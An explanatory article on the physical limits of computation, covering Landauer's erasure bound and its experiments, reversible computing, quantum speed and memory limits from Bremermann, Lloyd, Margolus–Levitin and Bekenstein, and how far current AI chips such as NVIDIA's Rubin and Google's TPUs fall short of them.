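# Physical limits of computation and how far current chips are from them

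## The energy cost of erasing a bit, and computing without erasure

The physical limits of computation are bounds that the laws of physics place on every device that processes information, whatever its design or materials. They determine how much heat a step of computation must release and how fast a system with a given amount of energy can change from one state to another. Energy released as heat leaves the machine, and the power supply has to replace it. The limits on speed concern energy held in the system during computation, which can stay there and be used for one step after another.

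A bit is the smallest unit of information and takes one of two values, usually 0 and 1. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers count the work of AI chips in FLOPs. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all current processors.

### Landauer's principle

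In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that erasing a bit must release heat. To erase a bit is to reset it to a fixed value, say 0, so that nobody can recover its earlier value. The bit could be in either of two states before the reset, but only one afterwards. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two distinct states into one, so the difference between 0 and 1 must pass from the memory into the surroundings, as a slight increase in the disorder of the atoms.

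Thermodynamics turns this into a number, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, set out the derivation for a memory cell in contact with surroundings at temperature T. Entropy measures how many states are open to a system. With two equally likely states, the entropy of the cell is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With one state it is zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell has lost. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

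Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The minimum energy needed to erase one bit, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.14×10^-21 joules, and multiplying by ln 2 (0.693) gives 2.9×10^-21 joules. At this limit, one joule would be enough for about 3.5×10^20 erasures.

The limit applies only to computations that lose information, though it is often misread as applying to every logical operation. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be recovered from its output and the limit does not apply. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information if the machine then discards the inputs. Four equally likely input pairs carry 2 bits, while the output, which is 0 in three cases out of four, carries 0.81. The loss of 1.19 bits must dissipate at least about 3.4×10^-21 joules.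 The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes a measurement in which a logically reversible operation on a bit with a signal energy of 30 kT dissipated only 0.01 kT, about a seventieth of the Landauer limit.

The philosopher of physics John Norton has objected since 2005 that the proofs wrongly treat ignorance of a bit's value as thermal disorder. He argues that a memory cell holding an unknown bit is still in one state or the other, and has no more states available to it than a cell holding a known bit. James Ladyman and colleagues replied in 2007 that an eraser must apply the same procedure to both starting values, and that an eraser that dissipated less heat than the limit could drive a cycle that turned heat entirely into work, violating the second law. Norton rejects this reply too, and argues that at molecular scale, overcoming thermal fluctuations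 takes more energy than kT ln 2 whether or not a step erases anything.

### Measuring the heat

No one could test the limit directly for half a century, until Bérut and colleagues reported their experiment in 2012. They stored a bit in the position of a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second created two wells where the bead could rest, about a micrometre apart with an energy barrier between them. The left well stood for 0 and the right well for 1. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser to lower the barrier, moved the cell holding the water so that the water dragged the bead towards the left well, and then raised the barrier again. They recorded the bead's path with a fast camera and used it to calculate the heat released.

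The drag phase lasted between 5 and 40 seconds. Slower erasures released less heat, and a fit to the data gave 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, compared with the theoretical limit of 0.693 kT. The limit applies only to the average, so individual runs sometimes released less heat, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead the right way. At most about 95% of runs ended with the bead in the correct well, and the team averaged the heat over only those runs, which is why *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes the experiment as a test under partial-erasure conditions.

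Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, measured the energy lost in erasing bits stored in the kind of material that hard disks use. Their bits were nickel-iron islands less than 100 nanometres across, each small enough to act as a single magnet that points "up" or "down". One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and another pushed every magnet towards the direction representing 1. The team tracked the magnetisation with reflected laser light and calculated the energy loss from the area of the loops that magnetisation traces as the field rises and falls. A full sweep took 20 minutes. Five trials at 300 K gave 6.1 ± 1.4 zeptojoules per bit (a zeptojoule is 10^-21 joules), and a separate set of runs gave 4.2 ± 0.9, against a limit of 2.9. The team calls the result consistent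 with the limit to within two standard deviations, which is true of the 4.2 figure, but 6.1 lies slightly outside that range. They attribute the excess to small misalignments among the magnets. None of these figures includes the energy needed to produce the magnetic fields.

In the most recent quantum test, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) examined a generalised form of Landauer's principle, which relates entropy change to energy flow in any process out of equilibrium. As described in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, they prepared two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms that could exchange particles, cut the connection within about two milliseconds, and followed the clouds for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the gas as the system and the rest as its environment, and reconstructed how entropy and energy changed in each. The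 changes matched the generalised principle. But the experiment didn't erase a bit, so it gives no heat per bit to compare with 0.693 kT, and the energy that passed to the environment was a minor term. An earlier paper, *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* by Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2018), does report a quantum erasure. They used one trapped ion with two internal states, equally likely at the start. As APS Physics explains, they partially erased this bit by coupling it to the ion's vibration, which served as the heat bath.

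*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) reports erasing a bit with 78% of the energy set by the Landauer limit. The experimenters added a delay to the feedback that controls their memory, which in effect cooled the system. When they reversed the sign of the delay, the system warmed and the energy needed rose to 120% of the limit. The feedback changes the conditions under which the limit applies, and the result does not violate the second law of thermodynamics.

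Ordinary cooling does not get round the limit either. Because kT ln 2 is proportional to temperature, a memory at 4.2 K, the temperature of liquid helium, has a limit about 70 times lower than one at room temperature. But a refrigerator must pump the heat up to room temperature, and even an ideal one brings the total energy back to kT ln 2 at 300 K. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (October 2026), Fridman, Keren and colleagues drove a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a superconducting film, back and forth between two positions at 4.2 K. The work per cycle was as low as four times the limit at that temperature, not counting refrigeration. The steady drive moved the bit without erasing it, and only a simulation puts the energy needed for erasure within an order of magnitude of the limit.

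### Why speed and reliability cost more

All the tests that came close to the limit were slow, and the reason is friction in a broad sense. A process that stays in balance with its surroundings at every moment wastes nothing, but it takes forever. In the bead experiment the average heat followed the formula

Q = kT ln 2 + B/τ,

where τ is the duration of the drag and B is about 8.15 kT-seconds. At τ = 12 seconds the extra term is as large as the limit itself. B depends on the device, and an electron in a transistor settles enormously faster than a bead in water, but the inverse relation is general for slow processes. Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, use a lower bound of the same form: the waste is at least a constant divided by the time allowed, and the constant grows with the distance between the starting and final distributions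 of states. The superconducting vortex showed the effect too. In the pair of positions with the lowest cost, the work rose about tenfold when Fridman and colleagues went from their low drive frequency to 100,000 cycles a second.

More reliable erasure takes more energy. An eraser that succeeds with probability p needs at least kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)], which is 0.19 kT for p = 0.8, 0.49 kT for p = 0.95, and approaches the full kT ln 2 as p approaches 1. The bit must also survive afterwards. Thermal noise carries a bit over a barrier of height E at a rate proportional to e^(−E/kT), so the time a bit lasts rises steeply with E. A barrier of 2.2 kT held the bead for about 10 seconds, and one of 8 kT held it for about 3,000. A chip with billions of transistors switching billions of times a second might well need to bring this factor down to 10^-25, which requires an E of about 58 kT,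 some 80 times the Landauer limit. The energy used to raise a barrier need not be wasted, but standard CMOS wastes it by discarding the whole energy of the signal each time it switches.

Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, tested whether a conventional memory chip could reach the limit if it ran slowly enough. They studied DRAM, the main working memory of computers, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. They built a silicon cell in which they could count single electrons at 300 K, and let the charge settle at each stage of the erasure. The heat still stayed above the limit, and it grew as errors became rarer. The cause is the shape of the energy landscape. Unlike the bead, which could rest in either of two wells, a capacitor has a single well, and a stored 0 or 1 is charge held away from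 the bottom. When erasure begins, that charge runs back to the balance point uncontrolled and its energy turns into heat, however slowly the erasure is run. Shimizu and colleagues expect the constraint to apply widely, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors.

Rolandi and colleagues list further losses from precise timing, voltage switching, leakage currents and moving data to and from memory. Together, these typically raise the energy cost to many orders of magnitude above Landauer's value. The gap for current AI chips is therefore mostly due to engineering, and Landauer's principle accounts for very little of the heat they produce.

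### Bennett's method

If only erasure requires a minimum amount of energy, a computer that erases nothing has no minimum energy requirement. This is called reversible computing, and the inputs of each step can be worked out from its outputs.

An ordinary AND gate loses information because three different input pairs produce an output of 0. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss by keeping both inputs, a and b, and flipping a third bit, c, only when a and b are both 1. Of the eight possible settings of the three bits, it swaps 110 with 111 and leaves the other six unchanged, so each output comes from exactly one input. If c starts at 0, it ends as a AND b. Applying the gate a second time returns c to 0.

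A long computation made of such gates soon fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them at the end would only postpone the energy dissipation. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* that a machine can avoid this by computing the answer, copying it, and then running the computation backwards. For example, to check whether three bits a, b and d are all 1, the machine puts a AND b on a blank bit t, then puts t AND d on a blank bit u, which now holds the answer. It copies u onto a blank output bit, which is reversible because the output bit was known to be 0. Then it applies the two gates again in reverse order, which returns first u and then t to 0. The memory now contains the original inputs, the answer and blank scratch space. Erasing the answer later would dissipate energy, but the amount depends on the length of the answer and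 not on the number of steps in the computation.

Computing without erasure takes more time and memory. Running the computation backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and in the simplest version the scratch memory grows with the length of the computation. Bennett showed in 1989 that a machine can use less memory if it clears its scratch space in stages, but it then has to repeat parts of the work.

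Logic of this kind saves energy only if the circuit also switches gradually. A conventional gate connects a capacitance C abruptly to a voltage V and loses ½CV² as heat. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat in a resistance R is (RC/t)CV². Engineers call this adiabatic switching. For t much longer than RC, doubling t halves the heat per operation. It also halves the number of operations per second, so the power falls to a quarter. Two chips running at half speed can therefore do the work of one at full speed with half the power, but they need twice as much silicon. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts "energy" by a factor of four, which is right for power but not for energy per operation.

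Leakage limits how much energy a circuit can save by running slowly. Transistors pass a little current even when they are off, and the energy lost that way grows with the time t that each operation takes. Total loss per operation then has the form A/t + Lt, where Lt is the leakage loss. The total is smallest at t = √(A/L), and running slower than that increases it. Error correction also requires erasure. Noise introduces random bits into a computation, and to remove them the machine must export their entropy, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 per bit. A reversible computer can keep this dissipation small only if errors are rare.

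### From test chips to molecular machines

Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) modelled standard logic gates in CMOS with a clocking scheme based on Bennett's method. Under pessimistic assumptions about 32-nanometre transistors, the modelled gates used about a tenth of the switching energy of ordinary CMOS.

Measured savings are so far much smaller. In August 2025, Vaire tested Ice River, a reversible-logic chip built in a 22-nanometre CMOS process. Its on-chip power supply, a resonator, raises and lowers the voltage smoothly and recovers part of the energy in each cycle. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in the trade publication EE Times, gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 MHz. The factor is the energy that a conventional abrupt supply would dissipate in the same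 circuit, divided by what the resonator dissipates, so the capacitor array used about 44% less energy and the adder about 29% less. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* gives a saving of around 30%, which is consistent with the adder figure.

Simulation had predicted a factor of 2, and Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire expected to halve the electricity for many computations. The adder is the more informative of the two circuits because it computes something, though Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised and put most of its effort into the resonator. Erik DeBenedictis, an outside specialist, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as proof of concept. A saving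 of 30% shows that energy recovery works in a commercial process, but it is far smaller than the savings of several orders of magnitude that make reversible computing interesting in the long run.

Estimates of that size come from designs that don't use electronics. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a computer in which molecular rods slide and block one another to perform logic. He calculated that such a processor could execute a billion instructions a second on about 60 nanowatts, or more than 10^16 instructions per second per watt. Each instruction would use about 6×10^-17 joules, roughly 20,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, but would involve many logic operations. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), Ralph Merkle and colleagues replaced the sliding rods with rigid links that turn on rotary joints. They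 concluded from simulations that a molecular version would be far more energy-efficient than electronic computers.

Both results depend on low friction. The designs assume that the parts are stiff, that every atom is in its intended place, and that drag shrinks as the parts move more slowly, so that slow enough motion wastes almost no energy. Drexler derived the drag from theory, and Merkle and colleagues used molecular simulation. Nobody has built either computer or has a method for manufacturing one, and a contaminated surface or a misplaced atom could add losses that the calculations leave out.

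## How energy and size limit speed and memory

A reversible computer can in principle run while dissipating almost no energy, but it must hold some energy to change state. Since the 1960s, physicists have tried to derive a limit on speed from that requirement. Their figures are around 10^50 operations per second for a kilogram of matter, counting all the energy the machine holds, including the energy equivalent of its mass.

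### Bremermann's limit

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2×10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He used "process" to mean sending bits along channels inside the machine, such as those between its memory and its arithmetic unit.

Bremermann assumed that the machine represents bits by energy levels. A machine of mass m has at most E = mc² of energy to use for this, where c is the speed of light. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty relation to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63×10^-34 joule-seconds. The best use of the energy is to divide it into units of size ΔE that carry one bit each. The machine can then read E/ΔE bits in a time h/ΔE, which gives a rate of

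mc²/h bits per second,

or 1.36×10^50 per kilogram. Bremermann rounded this up. He used the figure to argue that speed alone would never solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, such as the roughly 10^120 move sequences in chess. A computer with the mass of the Earth, processing 10^75 bits per second, would need 10^45 seconds to spend a single bit on each.

The weak point of Bremermann's derivation is its use of the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed in 1961 that an energy measurement can be both quick and exact. The relation limits how fast a system changes, as Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had worked out in 1945. A system whose energy has a spread ΔE needs at least a time h/(4ΔE) to reach a clearly different state. The review *Quantum speed limits* (Deffner and Campbell, 2017) calls Bremermann's treatment largely disputed. His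 derivation is still in use, though, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) presents the limit as a consequence of the uncertainty principle.

Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, reject the popular reading of the uncertainty relation on which his argument relies, but derive the same rate, E/h bits per second, for a signal of limited energy in a single channel. With many parallel channels, the maximum can rise above E/h in proportion to the logarithm of the number of channels, so E/h is not a universal limit.

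Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, objects that a one-kilogram machine processing its bits one at a time would need to finish each in about 7×10^-51 seconds, far less than the Planck time of about 10^-43 seconds, at which known physics stops being reliable. A signal also needs time to cross the processor, and a processor that is too small for its mass collapses into a black hole. From these conditions, Gorelik derives a maximum of about 10^43 bits per second for any mass. This limit applies only to serial machines, because a parallel machine can process many bits per second in total even if each step is slow.

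### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), gave the link between energy and speed a firmer basis. They proved that an isolated quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

t = h/4E

to reach a state that a measurement can distinguish with certainty from the starting state. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. The older bound, h/4ΔE, had left a loophole, because the spread ΔE can be as large as one likes while the average energy stays fixed.

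The proof is short. Quantum mechanics describes the starting state as a combination of states with definite energies E_n, with weights p_n that add up to 1. Each component turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is

S(t) = Σ p_n [cos(E_n t/ħ) − i sin(E_n t/ħ)],

where ħ is h/2π. The states are orthogonal when S(t) = 0, which requires the sum of the cosines and the sum of the sines both to be zero. For every x ≥ 0 it is true that

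cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

We set x = E_n t/ħ, multiply by p_n and add up over all n. The weighted average of the E_n is E, so when both sums are zero the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which gives t ≥ h/(4E).

A system in an equal superposition of the energies 0 and 2E reaches this limit exactly, alternating between two orthogonal states. A system that passes through a long series of different orthogonal states needs twice as long for each, h/2E. Each extra joule therefore allows at most about 3×10^33 more states per second in such a series.

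### One kilogram at the limit

The best-known application is by the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass is available as energy, it holds 9×10^16 joules, and if each operation takes the minimum time h/4E, the laptop can perform

4mc²/h = 5.4×10^50 operations per second.

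This is exactly four times Bremermann's figure, because the time per step is h/4E instead of h/E. Lloyd's early preprint, *Physical limits to computation* (1999), gave 2.7×10^50 because it treated the whole computer as passing through a long series of orthogonal states, with each step taking h/2E. The published version instead counts operations at separate gates, each of which flips between two states.

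Adding gates does not raise the total number of operations per second, because if N gates share the same energy, each runs at 1/N of the speed. According to Lloyd, nuclear spins in early quantum computers already flipped in the minimum time, h/4E, where E is the energy of the spin's interaction with the magnetic field. They were slow because that energy is tiny compared with the energy in their mass.

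Memory depends on entropy, and Lloyd estimated the maximum by treating the laptop as a litre of pure radiation with an energy of mc². The radiation would have a temperature of 5.9×10^8 K and enough states to store 2.1×10^31 bits. Including other particles would raise the figure only slightly. The laptop would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and Lloyd didn't suggest that anyone could build or control it. Each bit could flip about 10^19 times a second, or about 10^10 times while light crossed the case, so the laptop would have to work on an extremely parallel problem.

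Errors bring back dissipation, because each one produces at least one bit of entropy, which the laptop can remove only by radiating it through its surface. A cube with ten-centimetre sides at 5.9×10^8 K can radiate about 7×10^40 bits per second. At 5.4×10^50 operations per second, that allows roughly one error per 10^10 operations. Each radiated bit carries away kT ln 2 of energy, two million times as much as at room temperature, for a total of 4×10^26 watts. This is about the power output of the Sun, and it would use up the energy equivalent of the laptop's entire mass in less than a nanosecond.

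Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, with its atoms intact, is much lower and more informative. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stores one bit and electromagnetic forces flip it 10^15 times a second, the kilogram performs about 10^40 operations per second. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, a flip at that rate needs about 1.7×10^-19 joules, or one electronvolt, a typical energy for a chemical bond. The whole kilogram would hold only about 1.7 million joules for computing.

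If each of the 10^40 operations per second erased a bit at room temperature, the one-kilogram computer would dissipate at least 3×10^19 watts as heat, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if it computed reversibly and erased only one bit per 10^10 operations, to correct errors, it would dissipate 3 billion watts. No cooling system could remove that much heat from a kilogram of matter, so the computer could not sustain the speed its energy allows unless errors were far rarer.

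### Computing with a black hole

Compressing the laptop shortens the distance signals have to travel. The extreme case is a black hole, which would have a radius of 1.5×10^-27 metres for a mass of one kilogram. Lloyd's speed limit stays the same because the energy does, but memory falls to 3.8×10^16 bits. Flipping a bit now takes about as long as sending a signal around the hole, so the machine works serially.

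The only way to get an answer out of a black hole would be to read it from the Hawking radiation the hole gives off as it evaporates. This would work only if the radiation preserves information about what fell in. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most about 10^32 operations.

Lloyd has since become more doubtful. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) note that the number of operations in a hole's lifetime grows as the fourth power of its mass, while its storage capacity grows only as the square. Entropy from errors would exceed that capacity unless the error rate stayed below roughly (m_P/M)², where M is the hole's mass and m_P is the Planck mass, 2.2×10^-8 kilograms. For a one-kilogram hole, that means fewer than about one error in 10^15 operations. They conclude that error correction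 appears physically intractable even for very small holes. Decoding the radiation might also take an impractically long computation.

### Jordan's counterexample

Besides the theorem, Lloyd's speed limit relies on the assumption that every logical operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) disproved this assumption with an explicit design.

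The design builds on one by Richard Feynman. It has data qubits (quantum bits) and a clock made of other qubits. The clock behaves like a particle on a line of numbered sites. When the particle hops from site 5 to site 6, the interaction that moves it also applies the sixth gate to the data. Hopping back undoes the gate. If the particle is at one definite site, every hop leads to an orthogonal state, as Lloyd's reasoning requires.

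Jordan spreads the particle into a wave about as wide as the whole program. He adds stretches of idle steps, comparable in length to the program, before the first of its G gates and after the last. The wave starts over the first idle stretch, where no gate has acted, and drifts along the line to the second, where all G gates have acted. One hop hardly changes such a broad wave, so the states before and after the hop overlap almost completely. Over the whole run the system passes through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is.

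A broad wave can also have very little energy. With interactions of fixed strength, the average energy in Jordan's basic design falls as 1/G², where G is the number of gates, while the clock speed, in gates per unit of time, falls only as 1/G. The ratio of speed to energy therefore grows in proportion to G, without bound. In an example with 2G idle steps at each end, the computer has at least an 88% probability of having completed all G gates. When each gate runs is very uncertain, but the times shift together, so the gates stay in order.

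The Margolus–Levitin theorem still holds, since Jordan's computer reaches new orthogonal states no faster than it allows. (Jordan gives the minimum time as h/2E, not the h/4E that Margolus and Levitin proved, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The counterexample shows that the theorem can't be used as a limit on computing speed. A kilogram can reach a new orthogonal state at most 5.4×10^50 times per second, but nobody has shown that this limits how many operations it can perform. Deffner and Campbell accept that energy alone does not determine the speed of computation.

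Jordan still thinks it unlikely that the universe allows unlimited speed, and he names further assumptions that could restore a limit. One is a cap on the strength of interactions. To make the clock speed itself grow without bound at fixed energy, his designs need interactions whose strength grows as G or G², and he left open whether another design could avoid this. Another is a limit on both how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel. If signals move at speed v, a gate acting on two qubits a distance d apart takes at least d/v. For atoms 2×10^-10 metres apart and signals at the speed of light, this is 7×10^-19 seconds. A kilogram of 10^25 atoms could then perform roughly 10^43 operations per second, about a thousand times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter. Jordan also left open whether computation at such low energies could withstand noise and imperfect parts.

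### The Bekenstein bound

Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that energy and size together limit how much information a region can contain. For a system of energy E inside a sphere of radius R, the bound is

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits.

Jacob Bekenstein argued that if an object had more entropy than his bound allows, lowering it into a black hole could reduce total entropy, violating the second law of thermodynamics. William Unruh and Robert Wald objected in 1982 that the second law holds in this case without the bound. In 2008 Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound within quantum field theory.

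For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, Bekenstein's bound is 1.6×10^42 bits, nearly eleven orders of magnitude above Lloyd's 2×10^31. The figures differ because Bekenstein's bound applies to any system of that size and energy, whatever it is made of, while Lloyd calculated how much a litre of hot radiation would hold. The bound grows in proportion to radius times energy (RE), but the entropy of radiation grows only as (RE)^(3/4), and 10^42 to the power of three quarters is about 10^31.

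Black holes do reach the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole is far smaller than a litre. One that filled the litre sphere would have a mass of 4×10^25 kilograms, seven times that of the Earth. *The Search for Technosignatures* mistakenly gives about 10^17 bits as the most that a kilogram of any material can store, which is roughly Lloyd's figure for a black hole of that mass. The same kilogram can store far more when it takes up more space.

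### Planets, stars and the universe

In 2002 Lloyd extended his method to the observable universe. He calculated that it can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, on about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 bits if gravity can store information too. Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, uses a rougher calculation that leaves out numerical factors and obtains about 10^122 operations, at up to 10^106 per second. Both calculations use the Margolus–Levitin theorem with the energy the universe contains, so Jordan's objection affects them too.

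In 2004 Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated a limit on future computation from the energy it dissipates. They argued that because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a civilisation can only ever collect a finite amount of energy. The expansion also creates a background temperature of around 10^-30 K, below which nothing can cool by giving off heat to its surroundings. Dividing the available energy by the Landauer limit at that temperature, they found that no civilisation can process more than about 1.35×10^120 bits.

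Writers on the far future have imagined computers between these extremes. A Jupiter brain is a computer the size of a giant planet. A Matrioshka brain, which Robert Bradbury proposed in the 1990s, is a set of nested shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Larger machines have more energy and more surface for cooling, but signals take longer to cross them. Light takes about half a second to travel the width of Jupiter.

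For a shell around the Sun, the trade-off follows from the laws of radiation. The outermost shell needs a radius of about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun to radiate the Sun's whole output at 300 K, and light takes 29 minutes to cross it. At the Landauer limit, the shell could erase about 10^47 bits per second. Cooling it to 30 K would allow ten times as many erasures, but it would have to be a hundred times wider, and a signal would take two days to cross it. The machine could do a vast amount of work in parallel, but its parts could not coordinate quickly.

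If erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilisation might wait for the universe to cool before doing most of its computing. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed this in 2016 as the aestivation hypothesis, named after the dormancy of some animals in hot seasons. They calculated that a given store of energy could allow up to 10^30 times as many erasures in the far future as today, and suggested that we see no alien civilisations because they are saving their resources until then.

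Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain. The hypothesis assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending it into the cosmic background radiation. But the universe today is full of matter far from its maximum entropy, and a computer can transfer its unwanted bits there. Each bit erased uses up one bit of the matter's unused capacity for entropy, whatever the temperature, so a civilisation could erase as many bits this way now as later.

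## How far current chips are from the limits

NVIDIA's newest AI chip uses a few hundred times more energy per operation than one estimate of the minimum for CMOS, and several million times more than the Landauer limit. It is also about 34 orders of magnitude slower than Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter. The CMOS and Landauer figures are for the energy a machine dissipates, whereas Lloyd's limit depends on the energy it contains.

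### What the newest chips achieve

A chip's efficiency in FLOP per joule is its operations per second divided by its power in watts. The usual baseline is the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2022, which performs 989 trillion FP16 operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4×10^12 per joule.

NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, reached full production in 2026. NVIDIA rates it at 4×10^15 operations per second in FP16, 17.5×10^15 in FP8 and 35×10^15 in FP4. The company also advertises 50×10^15 in FP4, but that figure relies on a sparse mode that skips values close to zero, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so the lower figure is fairer. The specifications give no maximum power. An NVIDIA datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per chip in some projections, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* and a chart in MUFG's *AI Data Center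 Infrastructure* (2026) put the final rating at 2,300 watts. At 2,300 watts, Rubin performs 1.7×10^12 FP16, 7.6×10^12 FP8 or 1.5×10^13 FP4 operations per joule. At 1,800 watts, each figure would be 28% higher.

Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), performs 4.6×10^15 operations per second per chip, a rating that Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* (2025) identifies as FP8. A full system of 9,216 chips draws 10 megawatts, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), so it performs 4.3×10^12 FP8 operations per joule.

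*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the newer TPU 8t's speed as 12.6×10^15 FP4 operations per second and its performance per watt as up to twice Ironwood's, but doesn't give its wattage. Doubling Ironwood's figure gives 8.5×10^12 operations per joule. This may be too high for FP8, because the 8t runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8 and Ironwood has no comparable FP4 mode. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) links the gain in performance per watt to training that mixes number formats.

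All these figures assume that the arithmetic units are always busy, and most leave out the rest of the data centre. GPUs, the type of chip NVIDIA makes, account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 Rubin chips, which is 2,500 watts per chip. If every chip draws 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per chip are left for other processors, networking and cooling. Running that many chips therefore relies on power management, and NVIDIA notes in its software documentation that not every GPU needs its maximum power at once.

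### An estimate of the limit for CMOS

The best-known estimate of how efficient CMOS can become is by three researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²,

where E is the energy per FLOP. They chose 4-bit operations because these need the least energy, and gave each quantity a range of values that an ideal chip might reach.

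| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Transistor switches per FLOP, N_T | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre, C_L | 2×10^-11 to 2×10^-10 farads |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per FLOP, N | 30 to 3,000 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The estimated number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in any one operation, so the minimum is 30. The maximum of 3,000 assumes that control logic raises the number of transistors tenfold and that all of them switch. For the wires, the team assumed that each switch charges at least one wire about five times as long as the spacing between transistor gates. Wire capacitance has hardly changed in 15 years, so the bottom of its range, a tenth of today's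 value, is optimistic.

Ho and colleagues then drew random values from these ranges many times. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7×10^15 FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, because a simple multiplier for numbers twice as long needs four times as many gates. Dividing by 16 gives 2.9×10^14 FP16 operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

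Rubin's ratings support the square rule only in part. Going from FP16 to FP8 makes the chip 4.4 times faster, slightly more than the rule's factor of 4, but going from FP8 to FP4 only doubles its speed. The overall gain is 8.75-fold, compared with 16-fold under the rule. Ratings are an imperfect test, because they also depend on how much of the chip the designers gave to each format. But there is a physical reason to expect a gain smaller than 16-fold, because the energy needed to move a number grows only in proportion to its length. If the true factor were 8.75, the FP16 limit would be 5.4×10^14 operations per joule, and the H100 would be about 380 times below it.

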